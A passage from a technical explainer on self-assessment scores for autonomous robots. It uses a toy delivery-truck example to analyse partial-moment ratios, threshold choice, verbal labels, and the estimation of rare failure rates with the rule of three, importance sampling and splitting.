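| Long detour: +300 always | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toy distribution: +500 (90%), -1500 (10%) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Exposed route: +900 (70%), -1100 (30%) | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

At order 2, the exposed route scores higher than the toy plan, although the gang catches the truck three times as often on that route. The toy plan's captures come after more penalised steps, and squaring makes a shortfall of 1500 count nine times as much as a margin of 500. A dispatcher probably doesn't care much about the extra steps once the doughnuts are lost.

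Order 0 suits tasks with a yes-or-no result. It needs only a rule for telling success from failure, not a meaningful reward scale, and a developer can check it by counting real successes. Acharya and colleagues give the example of an air vehicle that reports 80% confidence in reaching its target within ten minutes. Most people can understand and use that report without any explanation of partial moments. However, order 0 treats all failures alike. At a threshold of 0, arriving one step late counts the same as losing the truck's load to the gang.

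Israelsen and colleagues prefer order 1 because users can understand its two parts as an average gain and an average loss. Both are in units of reward, so a designer can see what each contributes, but this helps only if those units mean something. The truck's rewards are arbitrary, and doubling the penalty for capture would lower the toy plan's order-1 score from 0.5 to 0.29 but leave its order-0 score at 0.8. Israelsen and colleagues also note that, because of the penalty for loitering, their score mostly reflects the truck's ability to reach the goal quickly and shows less of its ability to evade the gang.

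Order 2 gives the most weight to returns far from the threshold, which is useful when a very bad failure is much worse than several mild ones. Its two moments add up to the variance plus the squared distance from the mean to the threshold, which for the toy plan is 360,000 + 90,000 = 450,000. System designers may be familiar with such quantities, but Israelsen and colleagues think other users would find them harder to interpret. That seems right, since few dispatchers have a feel for squared reward points. The mean identity also no longer holds at order 2. The toy plan's mean is 300 above the threshold, but its order-2 score is 0.

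The UPM and LPM need not have the same order. Perelló describes a measure from investment analysis, the Upside Potential Ratio, which divides the order-1 UPM by the square root of the order-2 LPM. This penalizes large losses without rewarding large gains in the same way, and the square root keeps the units consistent. Israelsen and colleagues keep the orders equal for simplicity. Mixed orders would be worth examining for a robot whose failures vary greatly in seriousness.

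The order α and the steepness k are easy to confuse because both are exponents. The order applies to each margin before averaging, so it changes the relative weight of small and large margins, while the steepness applies to the averages. Setting α = 2 lowers the toy plan's score from 0.5 to 0, while setting k = 2 instead raises it to 0.8.

### What the synthetic cases reveal

Israelsen and colleagues test the order-1 score on 12 artificial distributions with a threshold of 0. Each puts all its probability on one or two outcomes, so a reader can check the results by hand.

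When the outcomes +25 and -5 are equally likely, the UPM is 12.5, the LPM is 2.5 and the score is 2/3. At order 0, the score would be 0, because success and failure are equally likely. Equally likely outcomes of -25 and +5 give a score of -2/3, and equally likely outcomes at equal distances above and below the threshold give 0. The score therefore combines how often the robot succeeds with how far its outcomes fall above or below the threshold.

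Different distributions can also have the same score, which Israelsen and colleagues present as a limitation of order 1. A moderately positive score could come from likely small gains with a remote chance of a large loss, or from likely small losses with a remote chance of a large gain. The following invented distributions all score 0.5.

| Possible returns | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
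| +100 (99%), -3300 (1%) | 0.98 | 0.50 | -0.83 |
| +500 (90%), -1500 (10%) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| +300 (50%), -100 (50%) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| +2700 (10%), -100 (90%) | -0.80 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The chance of success ranges from 99% to 10% across the four rows. If a dispatcher sent out the truck at all, the reasons would be very different in the top and bottom rows, but the order-1 score doesn't distinguish between them. Showing the probability of success next to the score would distinguish all four rows.

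Distributions with different spreads can also have the same score. Equally likely outcomes of +5 and -5 score 0, and so do +25 and -25. Moving every outcome five times as far from the threshold multiplies both partial moments by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

Israelsen and colleagues suggest resolving such ambiguities with an order of 2 or more, or with separate thresholds for gains and losses. A higher order separates the four distributions in the table, but it can't separate distributions that differ only in spacing. At order α, moving the outcomes five times as far from the threshold multiplies both moments by 5^α, and the factor still cancels in the score. Separate thresholds can distinguish these cases. If gains count from 0 but losses only below -10, the pair at ±5 has no losses and scores 1, while the pair at ±25 has a UPM of 12.5 and an LPM of 7.5 and scores 0.25. However,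 the user then has to supply two numbers, and part of the method's appeal was that it needed only one.

A score of I_O = 1 means the robot is certain to exceed the threshold, by however small a margin. Israelsen and colleagues explain it as certainty that the robot will "vastly overperform" the threshold, and I_O = -1 as certainty that it will grossly underperform, but their own synthetic cases contradict this. Two distributions that lie wholly above the threshold both score 1. In discussing them, the paper correctly interprets the score as certainty of exceeding the threshold and notes that the size of the positive outcomes does not affect it.

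If the truck always arrives after nine penalised steps, one fewer than the dispatcher allows, it earns +100 every time and scores 1. If it earns +900 in 99% of runs and -100 in the other 1%, it scores 0.998, although its average return is almost nine times as high. If it always arrives after 11 penalised steps, it scores -1, because it delivers the doughnuts every time but one step late.

### The finance behind the formula

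The same problem arose in finance long before it did in robotics. The average return and its variance don't distinguish unexpectedly high returns from unexpectedly low ones, and what counts as a loss depends on how much the investor needed to earn. In 1977, Bawa and Lindenberg suggested that the order-1 lower partial moment (LPM) could replace variance as the measure of risk.

*Gain, Loss, and Asset Pricing* (Bernardo and Ledoit, 2000) defines the gain-loss ratio as an investment's expected gain divided by its expected loss, after subtracting what the investor paid, with interest. Suppose there is no interest, and an option pays 1 in one of three equally likely futures and nothing in the other two. At a price of 1/3, the expected gain is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and the expected loss is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The ratio is 1, so the price is fair to an investor who is indifferent to risk. On the robot's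 scale, the threshold takes the place of the price, and a fair price corresponds to a score of 0.

Bernardo and Ledoit can also adjust the probabilities to give more weight to futures in which the investor is poor. Outcome assessment uses the world model's probabilities without adjustment.

An infinite gain-loss ratio means that the investment can gain but never lose, which is called arbitrage in finance. It makes sense to rate even a tiny sure profit as infinitely good, because in an ideal market the investor can multiply it by buying more. The dispatcher can't do the same with a truck that is certain to arrive with one step to spare, because the delivery happens only once. The top score is therefore less justified in robotics than in finance.

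Keating and Shadwick (2002), in *A Universal Performance Measure*, reached the same ratio by another route and named it Omega. They start from the cumulative distribution F(x), the probability of a return of x or less, and compare two areas:

Ω(z*) = ∫ from z* to ∞ of (1 - F(x)) dx / ∫ from -∞ to z* of F(x) dx

For the toy plan at a threshold of 0, the upper area is a rectangle 500 wide and 0.9 high, and the lower area is a rectangle 1500 wide and 0.1 high. Their areas, 450 and 150, equal the partial moments, so Omega is 3. Perelló proves the general equivalence using integration by parts. The proof requires very large gains and losses to be rare enough that both averages are finite.

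Keating and Shadwick show that Omega always equals 1 at the mean and falls steadily as the threshold rises. The order-1 score therefore equals 0 at the mean and also falls as the threshold rises. In statistics, the threshold that gives a particular score is called an expectile. Keating and Shadwick also show that the full Omega curve, taken over all thresholds, contains all the information in the distribution. A robot that reports the score at one threshold gives the user only a single point on that curve.

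The name "Omega ratio" has caused some confusion because it is used for two different ratios. In finance, it means the order-1 ratio. Israelsen and colleagues use it for the order-0 ratio, the odds of success against failure, and describe the forecasts of Acharya and colleagues as using the Omega version of the score. They cite Kapsos, Zymler and colleagues' *Optimizing the Omega ratio using linear programming* for the name, but that paper belongs to the finance literature on Keating and Shadwick's measure. For the toy plan, the order-1 ratio is 3 and the order-0 ratio is 9. "Success odds" is a safer name for the order-0 ratio.

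The mistake is understandable, because descriptions of the measure often confuse the two. Israelsen and colleagues (2018) describe the UPM/LPM score as comparing the probability mass on each side of the threshold, which is true only for order 0. Keating and Shadwick themselves begin by comparing odds, using two investments with normally distributed returns that have the same mean of 7 but variances of 1.44 and 2.25. At a threshold of 8, the odds of a gain are 0.254 and 0.338. Omega, which also counts the size of the gains and losses, is about 0.12 and 0.18.

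For bell curves, the extra arithmetic may add little. *Omega and Sharpe ratio* (Benhamou, Guez and Paris, 2019) proves that Omega then depends only on the Sharpe ratio, which here is the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the threshold. The paper extends the result to other elliptical distributions, some of which have much heavier tails, and concludes that Omega is oversold. If returns follow a bell curve with a mean one standard deviation above the threshold, the robot succeeds 84% of the time. Its order-0 score is 0.68 and its order-1 score is 0.86, so weighting by margin can raise a score as well as lower it.

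The truck's returns don't follow a bell curve, so plans with the same Sharpe ratio can have different order-1 scores. The toy plan and the earlier plan with the same mean and standard deviation (+600 with probability 0.8, -900 with probability 0.2) both have a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, but their order-1 scores are 0.50 and 0.45 respectively. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would score 0.56. The Sharpe ratio misses these differences, though they are small in this example.

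### What remains of prospect theory

Israelsen and colleagues chose the ratio partly because it was easy to compute, but they also wanted a score that matches the way people judge uncertain results. They started from cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) developed in *Advances in Prospect Theory* to describe how people choose between risky options.

The theory differs from expected utility in several ways. People judge a result more by its gain or loss from a reference point than by the total they end up with. They weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. They are less sensitive to changes farther from the reference point, so going from no loss to a loss of 100 feels like a bigger step than going from a loss of 1400 to 1500. They also give too much weight to small chances of extreme results. The theory represents these effects with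 a value function, which turns gains and losses into felt value, and a weighting function, which distorts the cumulative probabilities.

A planner could calculate such a value for each plan, but it would need the particular dispatcher's two functions, which are hard to measure. Israelsen and colleagues use partial moments because these require neither function. They call the general family of partial moments compatible with prospect theory, since it includes the theory's usual value functions as special cases. But those cases need different orders for gains and losses, and the score uses order 1 for both.

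At order 1, the score keeps prospect theory's reference point as the threshold and still counts gains and losses separately. However, a point of loss counts as much as a point of gain, the thousandth point counts as much as the first, and the probabilities are not distorted. If the value and weighting functions are straight lines, prospect theory's total is UPM minus LPM, which equals the mean return minus the threshold. Diminishing sensitivity would require an order between 0 and 1, but Israelsen and colleagues define the ratio only for whole numbers. Order 2 has the opposite effect, because each further point of loss counts more than the one before.

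The score leaves out loss aversion, and the omission is large enough to matter. Andries, in *Risk pricing under gain-loss asymmetry*, cites Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people required a possible gain of $280 to make up for a possible loss of $150. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the order-1 score of that gamble is (280 - 150)/(280 + 150) = 0.30. A typical person would feel neutral about the gamble, but the scale puts neutral at 0. Someone with ordinary loss aversion could therefore see a mildly positive score and still reasonably keep the truck at home.

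A designer could correct for this by multiplying the LPM by 280/150, or about 1.87, before computing the score. The toy plan would then score 0.23 instead of 0.5. But a dispatcher who is already wary of losses would probably discount the lower score again, counting the same aversion twice. The designer may never have met the dispatcher, so the size of the correction would also be a guess. The plain order-1 score leaves the dispatcher to judge how much extra weight losses deserve, provided the dispatcher knows that none has been added already.

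## Setting the threshold and wording the report

Someone must set the threshold, z*, before the software can compute a score. Israelsen and colleagues leave this to an evaluator, who might be the dispatcher, the bakery's owner, a systems engineer or a city roads official. They could reasonably want different things from the same truck, and few will have seen its reward function.

### Where a threshold can come from

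The simplest choice is z* = 0, the break-even return, at which the penalties for time on the road cancel the reward for arriving. The time limit it implies is the arrival reward divided by the penalty per step, which gives ten penalised steps for the truck. A designer can choose 0 without knowing either number but needs both to work out the limit. In their tests of solver quality, Israelsen and colleagues raised the arrival reward to 2000 and set the penalty at 200 per step in some tests and 100 in others, so the limit would be ten or 20 steps. In the older VIP version, where the penalty is 1 per step, it would be 1000. A designer who adjusts the rewards to improve the truck's driving can therefore also change the time limit, perhaps without noticing.

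A dispatcher is more likely to think in minutes than in reward points. With the truck's rewards, a limit of n penalised steps becomes z* = 1000 - 100n, so a limit of six steps becomes +400. A designer can do this conversion for the dispatcher, but has to know every term in the reward function. Even then, the conversion works only for limits under 20 steps. A limit of 25 steps becomes -1500, which is also the return if the gang catches the truck after five steps, so the software would count that capture as a success. Without a penalty for loitering, no threshold on the return could express a time limit. Israelsen and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty would make z* harder to specify consistently.

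The software can also score times instead of rewards, so the person who sets the threshold doesn't need to know anything about the reward function. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) gave a small ground robot a limit of 60 seconds of autonomous driving and scored its simulated driving times against that limit.

A threshold may also come from a company policy, a design specification, or a professional or legal body. A policy that deliveries must arrive within 15 steps converts easily to a reward threshold of -500. Many standards don't convert. Israelsen and colleagues list the rate of successful deliveries, the fraction of doughnuts damaged and the number of police tickets. A required success rate of 95% applies to many runs, whereas z* applies to one, and the truck's reward function has no terms for damaged doughnuts or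 police tickets. Somebody who knows the reward function has to compare it with the standard, term by term, and find another measure for anything the function leaves out.

The last source is the user's own minimum. Israelsen and colleagues (2018) describe the threshold as a minimally acceptable cumulative reward, which suggests asking the user for a number. This option requires the most knowledge, and the user is the least likely to have it. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, object that a user can't set a minimum reward without knowing the reward function. Israelsen and colleagues concede that making sure evaluators can set standards knowledgeably and without bias could be "a major undertaking".

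A designer could instead ask the user whether arriving after six steps would be acceptable, then seven, then eight. If seven is the most the user accepts, the threshold is +300. The answers show how much lateness the user tolerates, but not how much worse a capture would be.

### How far the threshold decides the score

These examples have produced four thresholds for one truck. For the toy distribution (+500 with probability 0.9, -1500 with probability 0.1), the score at any threshold between the two returns is

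I_O = (300 - z*) / (600 - 0.8z*).

| Step limit | Threshold | UPM | LPM | Score | Runs that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | -500 | 900 | 100 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 450 | 150 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 7 | +300 | 180 | 180 | 0.00 | 90% |
| 6 | +400 | 90 | 190 | -0.36 | 90% |

The truck arrives after five penalised steps in 90% of runs, so it meets each of the four limits 90% of the time. The score still falls as the limit gets stricter, because every arrival has a smaller margin and every capture a larger shortfall. With a limit of five steps, the arrivals have no margin left and the score is -1.

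A score therefore means little without its threshold. If a plan's returns vary at all, raising the threshold from the worst return to the best lowers the score continuously from 1 to -1, so every such plan scores 0.5 at some threshold. Anyone free to choose the threshold after seeing the rollouts can produce almost any score. Israelsen and colleagues count the external standard as a partial safeguard against overconfidence because it is fixed, but this only works if the evaluator sets it before seeing the results.

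### The confidence profile

The remedy is to report the score at many thresholds. Israelsen and colleagues call the curve a confidence profile. They cite Acharya and colleagues for an example, but that paper shows histograms of outcomes, not a curve of scores. A profile takes almost no extra computation because the software can reuse the same rollouts at every threshold. Conlon and colleagues, who plot profiles for a simulated aircraft, needed about 47 seconds to simulate a set of 25 runs and about half a millisecond to analyse it.

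The steepness of the curve shows how much the returns vary. The long detour, which always returns +300, scores 1 at every threshold below +300 and -1 at every threshold above it. The toy plan's score falls slowly from 1 at -1500 to 0.5 at 0, then drops from 0 to -1 between +300 and +500. The exposed route (+900 with probability 0.7, -1100 with probability 0.3) has a flatter curve over the thresholds in the table, falling from 0.69 at -500 to -0.13 at +400. It scores lower than the toy plan at thresholds below +300 and higher at thresholds above +300, where its faster arrivals leave more margin.

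All three plans have a mean of 300, so each plan's score changes sign at 300. A dispatcher who saw only that point would think the plans equally risky. Few dispatchers will want to study a curve, but the scores at two or three familiar limits, such as 6, 10 and 15 steps, would be enough to tell these plans apart.

### Expectiles: fixing the score and reporting the threshold

A user can also work backwards, fixing the score and looking up the threshold that produces it. This threshold is the expectile, which generalises the mean. The mean of Z is the number m that makes the average squared error, E[(Z - m)²], as small as possible. The expectile of level q, where q is between 0 and 1, minimises the same average with different weights on returns above and below m:

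q E[max(Z - m, 0)²] + (1 - q) E[max(m - Z, 0)²]

When q = 0.5, the weights are equal and the expectile is the mean. A lower q gives more weight to returns below m, which lowers m.

Wagner and Uryasev (2019), in *Portfolio Optimization with Expectile and Omega Functions*, credit the definition to Newey and Powell (1987). Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives a simpler condition, in which both partial moments use m as their threshold:

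q × UPM = (1 - q) × LPM

The ratio UPM/LPM is therefore (1 - q)/q. Putting this ratio into the formula for the score, s, gives

s = ((1 - q) - q) / ((1 - q) + q) = 1 - 2q, so q = (1 - s)/2.

The threshold at which the score equals s is thus the expectile of level (1 - s)/2. Wagner and Uryasev prove the same link for the Omega ratio. They state it only for ratios above 1, which correspond to positive scores, because they are interested in measuring risk. The algebra also works for negative scores.

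The toy plan scores 0.5 at a threshold of 0, which should make 0 its 0.25-expectile. Both sides of the condition, 0.25 × 450 and 0.75 × 150, equal 112.5. By the same formula, the thresholds -500, +300 and +400 are the expectiles at levels 0.1, 0.5 and about 0.68, respectively.

A robot could use this to report the strictest standard it can meet at a fixed score. At a score of 0.5, that standard is a return of 0 (a limit of ten steps) for the toy plan and -225 (just over 12 steps) for the exposed route. For the detour, it is a return of +300 (seven steps), although the detour's score jumps from 1 to -1 there without passing through 0.5. A dispatcher can compare these step limits more easily than scores on an abstract scale. The software can find each limit by trial and error, raising the threshold when the score is too high and lowering it when the score is too low.

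A plan's return can fall below its expectile, so the expectile is not a return that the robot can promise. The toy plan's 0.25-expectile is 0, but one run in ten returns -1500. An expectile also differs from a quantile because it depends on how far returns fall below a value, not just how often. The toy plan's 0.25-quantile is +500, because only a tenth of its returns are lower.

The level sets an exchange rate between losses and gains. At level 0.25, a point of shortfall counts as much as three points of margin, so fixing the score at 0.5 means adopting that rate. Users could choose a rate that suits their own caution. The gamble that people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments found neutral scores 0.30. The toy plan reaches that score at a threshold of about +156, so someone with ordinary loss aversion could accept the plan with a limit of nine steps but not eight.

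### Separate thresholds for gains and losses

For some users, a range of outcomes is neither good nor bad. A dispatcher might be pleased with an arrival in under 10 steps, annoyed by one after more than 13, and have no strong feelings about anything in between. Israelsen and colleagues' general formula allows for this by setting separate thresholds for the minimum acceptable gain (g⁺) and the maximum acceptable loss (l⁻), with a neutral band between them.

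Suppose the truck arrives after five steps in 70% of runs (+500) and after 12 steps in 20% (-200), and the gang catches it after five steps in the other 10% (-1500). With a single threshold of 0, the UPM is 350, the LPM is 40 + 150 = 190 and the score is 0.30. With g⁺ = 0 and l⁻ = -300, the late arrivals fall in the neutral band. The UPM is still 350, but the LPM drops to 0.1 × 1200 = 120 and the score rises to 0.49.

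Only about half of that rise comes from ignoring the late arrivals, which alone would give a score of 0.40. The rest comes from the captures, because their shortfall is now measured from -300 instead of 0, so each one counts as 1200 points instead of 1500. A wider band therefore makes the worst failures count for less, which the dispatcher didn't ask for. A designer who only wants to excuse lateness could ignore returns within the band but still measure the captures from 0.

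With separate thresholds, the score's relationship to the mean and to expectiles also no longer holds, because it depends on measuring gains and losses from the same point. If every run falls in the band, the score is undefined. Any report that uses a band should give the share of runs inside it, here 20%, because the score describes only the runs outside it.

### From numbers to words

Developers often turn the score into a label before showing it to a user. Two papers give their cut-offs for these labels, one on a scale from -1 to 1 and the other on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column of the table converts the second set to the first scale by doubling each number and subtracting 1.

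| Label | Conlon and colleagues (-1 to 1) | Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (0 to 1) | Converted to -1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | -1 to -0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | -1 to -0.5 |
| Bad | -0.5 to -0.1 | 0.25 to 0.4 | -0.5 to -0.2 |
| Fair | -0.2 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | -0.2 to 0.2 |
| Good | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.75 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Very good | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

After conversion the two sets agree, except at the top of "bad". Conlon and colleagues end that range at -0.1 but start "an even chance" at -0.2 in a worked example, so a score of -0.15 could have either label. The -0.1 is probably a mistake. Confusing the two scales would do more harm, since a score of 0.5 is at the top of "good" on one and in the middle of "fair" on the other.

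Conlon and colleagues explain the labels as statements about chance. "Good" means a high but not certain chance of achieving the outcome, "fair" means an even chance, and "bad" means a high but not certain chance of failing. These explanations fit a score that counts the runs that meet the threshold, but not one that also weighs how far each run lands above or below it. The toy truck has a 90% chance of meeting each of the four limits in the earlier table, yet its labels would be "very good", "good", "fair" and "bad". Different chances can also get the same label. The earlier distribution with a 10% chance of +2700 and a 90% chance of -100 scores 0.5 at a threshold of 0, so it is also labelled "good".

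Neither paper gives a reason for its cut-offs, which Conlon and colleagues credit to Israelsen's 2019 doctoral thesis. In terms of the ratio of UPM to LPM, "good" starts where the expected margin is 1.5 times the expected shortfall, and "very good" starts where it is three times. The words may not suit these ratios, since the neutral gamble, with its score of 0.30, would be "good" although it leaves a typical person indifferent. The truck experiment with 255 participants put its scores into words, but it compared reports with no reports, so it did not test the choice of cut-offs.

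The cut-offs also assume a steepness of k = 1. With k = 2, the toy plan's label at a threshold of 0 changes from "good" to "very good". Lowering the threshold by one reward point, to -1, changes the label in the same way, because the score rises slightly, to 0.501. Sampling variation can also change the label. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir ran ten rollouts for each assessment, and ten rollouts of the toy plan have a 35% chance of including no captures, in which case the score is 1.

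Acharya and colleagues avoid most of these problems by including the limit in the sentence, as in "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". A report for the truck could do the same and add the score: "The truck has a 90% chance of arriving uncaught within ten steps. In the other 10%, the gang takes the load. The score against the ten-step limit is 0.5, on a scale from -1 to 1."

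## When failures are rare

Rare failures can make the score misleading for two reasons. Many small gains can outweigh a rare disaster, even when the predicted return distribution is exactly right. And when the planner has only a limited number of rollouts, the disaster may not appear in any of them.

### How small gains outweigh a rare disaster

Suppose the gang has left town and the only remaining danger is that the truck hits a pedestrian. In 999 runs out of 1,000, it arrives after five penalised steps and returns +500. In the remaining run it hits someone, and a large penalty takes the return to -100,000. At a threshold of 0, the UPM is 0.999 × 500 = 499.5 and the LPM is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100, so

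I_O = (499.5 - 100) / (499.5 + 100) = 0.67.

By Conlon and colleagues' cut-offs, this score is "very good". A third set, in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, starts "very good" at 0.75, so the same score is only "good". Neither label would lead a dispatcher to expect an injured pedestrian in every 1,000 deliveries. At that rate, a depot that makes 200 deliveries a day could expect one such injury every five days.

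More rollouts can't correct this, because the score of 0.67 is calculated correctly. One crash cancels the margins of 200 arrivals, and there are 999 arrivals for every crash. The score stays positive until the truck hits someone in about one run in 200. That is reasonable only if reward points measure harm and punctuality on a common scale, but the designer may have picked the crash penalty with little thought. The score would be 0.82 if a crash returned -50,000, and about 0 if it returned -500,000.

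Israelsen and colleagues suggest a higher order for such cases. At order 2, the pedestrian example scores -0.95. But squaring makes one crash cancel 40,000 arrivals instead of 200, and nobody chose either ratio. Multiplying losses by 1.87 to allow for ordinary loss aversion lowers the order-1 score only to 0.46. Conditional value at risk averages only the worst returns, so it limits the offsetting more directly. The simplest safeguard is a separate limit on the probability of a crash, which arrivals can't offset.

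### Rollouts that contain no failures

The planner has to estimate the LPM from rollouts. If no rollout has a reward below the threshold, the estimated LPM is zero and the score is exactly 1. The table shows how often this would happen in the pedestrian example and how a single crash would affect the score.

| Rollouts | Chance of no crash | Score with no crash | Score with one crash |
|---|---|---|---|
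| 10 | 99.0% | 1 | -0.91 |
| 25 | 97.5% | 1 | -0.79 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1 | 0.96 |

The published assessments described earlier used all four of these sample sizes. With 25 rollouts, the number used for the aircraft, the truck's score is either 1 or at most -0.79, so it can't be close to the correct 0.67.

The estimated LPM is still right on average. It is 0 for most batches of 25 rollouts and 4000 or more for the rest, which averages 100. But the score can't go below -1, so the few batches with a huge LPM don't offset the many that score 1. Over many batches, the average score would be 0.96.

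With 10,000 rollouts, the expected number of crashes is ten, with a standard deviation of about three. Seven crashes give a score of 0.75 and 13 give 0.59, so even a sample this large can't determine the score to two decimal places.

The relative standard error of a failure rate p estimated from N rollouts is about 1/√(pN), so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. In the pedestrian example, that means 100,000 rollouts, which would take more than two days at the aircraft simulator's speed.

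### The rule of three

A clean set of rollouts does limit how high the failure rate can be. If each rollout fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of N clean rollouts is (1 - p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives the exact upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/N)

For N = 25, the limit is 11.3%. If the true failure rate were any higher, 25 rollouts without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. A score of 1 from 25 rollouts is therefore compatible with a failure in one run out of every nine.

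For larger samples, the limit is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly -3 and log(1 - p) is close to -p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report operations without complications. They advise using it for more than 30 cases. For 25 cases, it gives 12% instead of 11.3%.

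When some rollouts do fail, the exact limit is the highest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. One failure in 25 rollouts gives a limit of 17.6%. The textbook interval based on the standard error is useless for a clean sample, because the estimated standard error is zero when no rollouts fail. Wilson's interval, a common correction, gives a one-sided limit of 9.8% for 25 clean rollouts, which is a little too low. Bai (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, finds that the textbook and Wilson intervals are not always valid for rare events, though their widths are close to those of valid intervals.

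These limits depend on the runs being independent. Rollouts from one simulator are independent if each uses fresh random draws, but real test drives may not be, since a fault that causes one failure can cause the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this by letting the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed. When failures cluster, a series of runs without failures is weaker evidence that failures are rare. The limits also apply only to the simulator, so if it contains no pedestrians, even a million rollouts without failures can't be used to estimate the chance of hitting one.

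### From a failure rate to an interval for the score

The limit on the failure rate becomes a lower limit on the score once two more numbers are available. Let G be the average margin of the successful rollouts and L the largest shortfall that a failure could cause. If p is the upper limit on the failure rate, the lowest plausible score is

((1 - p)G - pL) / ((1 - p)G + pL).

The upper end of the interval is 1, because a clean sample can't rule out a failure rate of zero. With G = 500, the lower ends are:

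| Clean rollouts | Highest failure rate | L = 1500 | L = 100,000 | L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 0.45 | -0.92 | -0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.98 | 0.25 | -0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

The rollouts give N and G but no information about L, because none of them failed. Without a limit on L, the lower end is -1 no matter how many clean rollouts there are, so someone has to assume a worst loss.

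The reward function and the horizon sometimes determine the worst possible return. Under the truck's original rewards, with a horizon of 50 steps, it is -5900, from a capture at the last step. With that limit, 25 clean rollouts that each return +500 give a score between -0.20 and 1. Other reward functions have no such limit, for example if the penalty grows with the speed of a crash. The designer must then choose a limit and tell the user what it is, because one can't extrapolate from the worst observed losses when there are none.

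The interval is also worth computing when a few rollouts fail. One crash in 1,000 rollouts gives the pedestrian example its correct score of 0.67, but the true crash rate could be as high as 0.47%, which would reduce the score to about 0.02.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. It has four steps:

1. Choose a proposal, which is a new set of probabilities for the simulator's random events. For example, pedestrians might step into the road 100 times as often.
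2. Run the rollouts with these probabilities.
3. Give each rollout a weight w, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.
4. Average the weighted shortfalls:

LPM ≈ (1/N) Σ wᵢ max(z* - Zᵢ, 0)

*Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) gives the formula for estimating a failure probability, using a function that marks each run as a failure or not. Replacing that function with the shortfall gives an estimate of the LPM instead. The best proposal distribution then draws each failure in proportion to its original probability times its shortfall, so it favours the failures that contribute most to the LPM.

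Suppose the proposal raises the chance of a crash from 0.001 to 0.5. Each crash then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and adds 200 points to the sum instead of 100,000. In 77% of batches of 25 rollouts, between 10 and 15 rollouts crash, which puts the LPM between 80 and 120. Another 25 ordinary rollouts will usually give a UPM of 500, and the score is then between 0.61 and 0.72. Without the proposal, 50 rollouts would almost always give a score of 1.

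That example assumes the designer already knows how to cause a crash. Usually an algorithm must learn a proposal, which takes many additional rollouts. It also needs access to the simulator's random draws and their probabilities. A run's weight is the product of one ratio for each step, so over a long run a poor proposal can make a few weights enormous.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, let the proposal depend on the system's current state. The cross-entropy method in their comparison learns a proposal that ignores the state. They tested their method on four simulated systems, with ten trials of 50,000 samples each. The table shows the average size of the error as a percentage of the true failure rate.

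| System | True failure rate | Ordinary rollouts | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.0020% | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 0.0059% | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.0022% | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 0.0066% | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The "true" rates are estimates from ten million ordinary rollouts. For the pendulum, these include only about 196 failures, which gives a standard error of 7%, so the test can't reliably distinguish an error of 6% from zero.

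The pendulum also shows that importance sampling can produce wrong estimates that look reliable. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. The resulting estimates were about half the true failure rate, yet they varied little from trial to trial. Ordinary rollouts gave erratic estimates, which at least made the problem visible. If importance sampling also found only half the true rate in the pedestrian example, the LPM would be 50 instead of 100 and the score would rise from 0.67 to 0.82.

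A common protection is a defensive mixture, which draws a share α of the rollouts from the learned proposal and the rest from the original model. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 - α), or 2 when α is 0.5. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this cap to prove an upper limit on the failure probability at confidence 1 - β:

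weighted failure rate + √(2V log(2/β)/N) + 7W log(2/β)/(3(N - 1))

V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The test of the limit used a car that must brake behind another. Its starting positions were safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but in the test it managed only 3. As the number of samples, N, grew, the gap between the limit and the true failure rate shrank at about 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for ordinary sampling.

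The guaranteed limit is loose for small samples. With α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, its last term alone is about 17/N, nearly six times the rule of three. For a crash rate of 0.001, even a perfect proposal would need roughly 100,000 rollouts before this limit became tighter than the ordinary one. The weighted estimate is accurate with far fewer rollouts, but without the same guarantee.

### Multilevel splitting

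Splitting leaves the simulator's probabilities alone and restarts the rollouts that come closest to failure. It needs a measure of progress towards failure, such as the distance between truck and pedestrian. With levels at 10 metres, 3 metres and contact, the procedure is:

1. Run 1,000 rollouts and record the fraction that come within 10 metres of a pedestrian.
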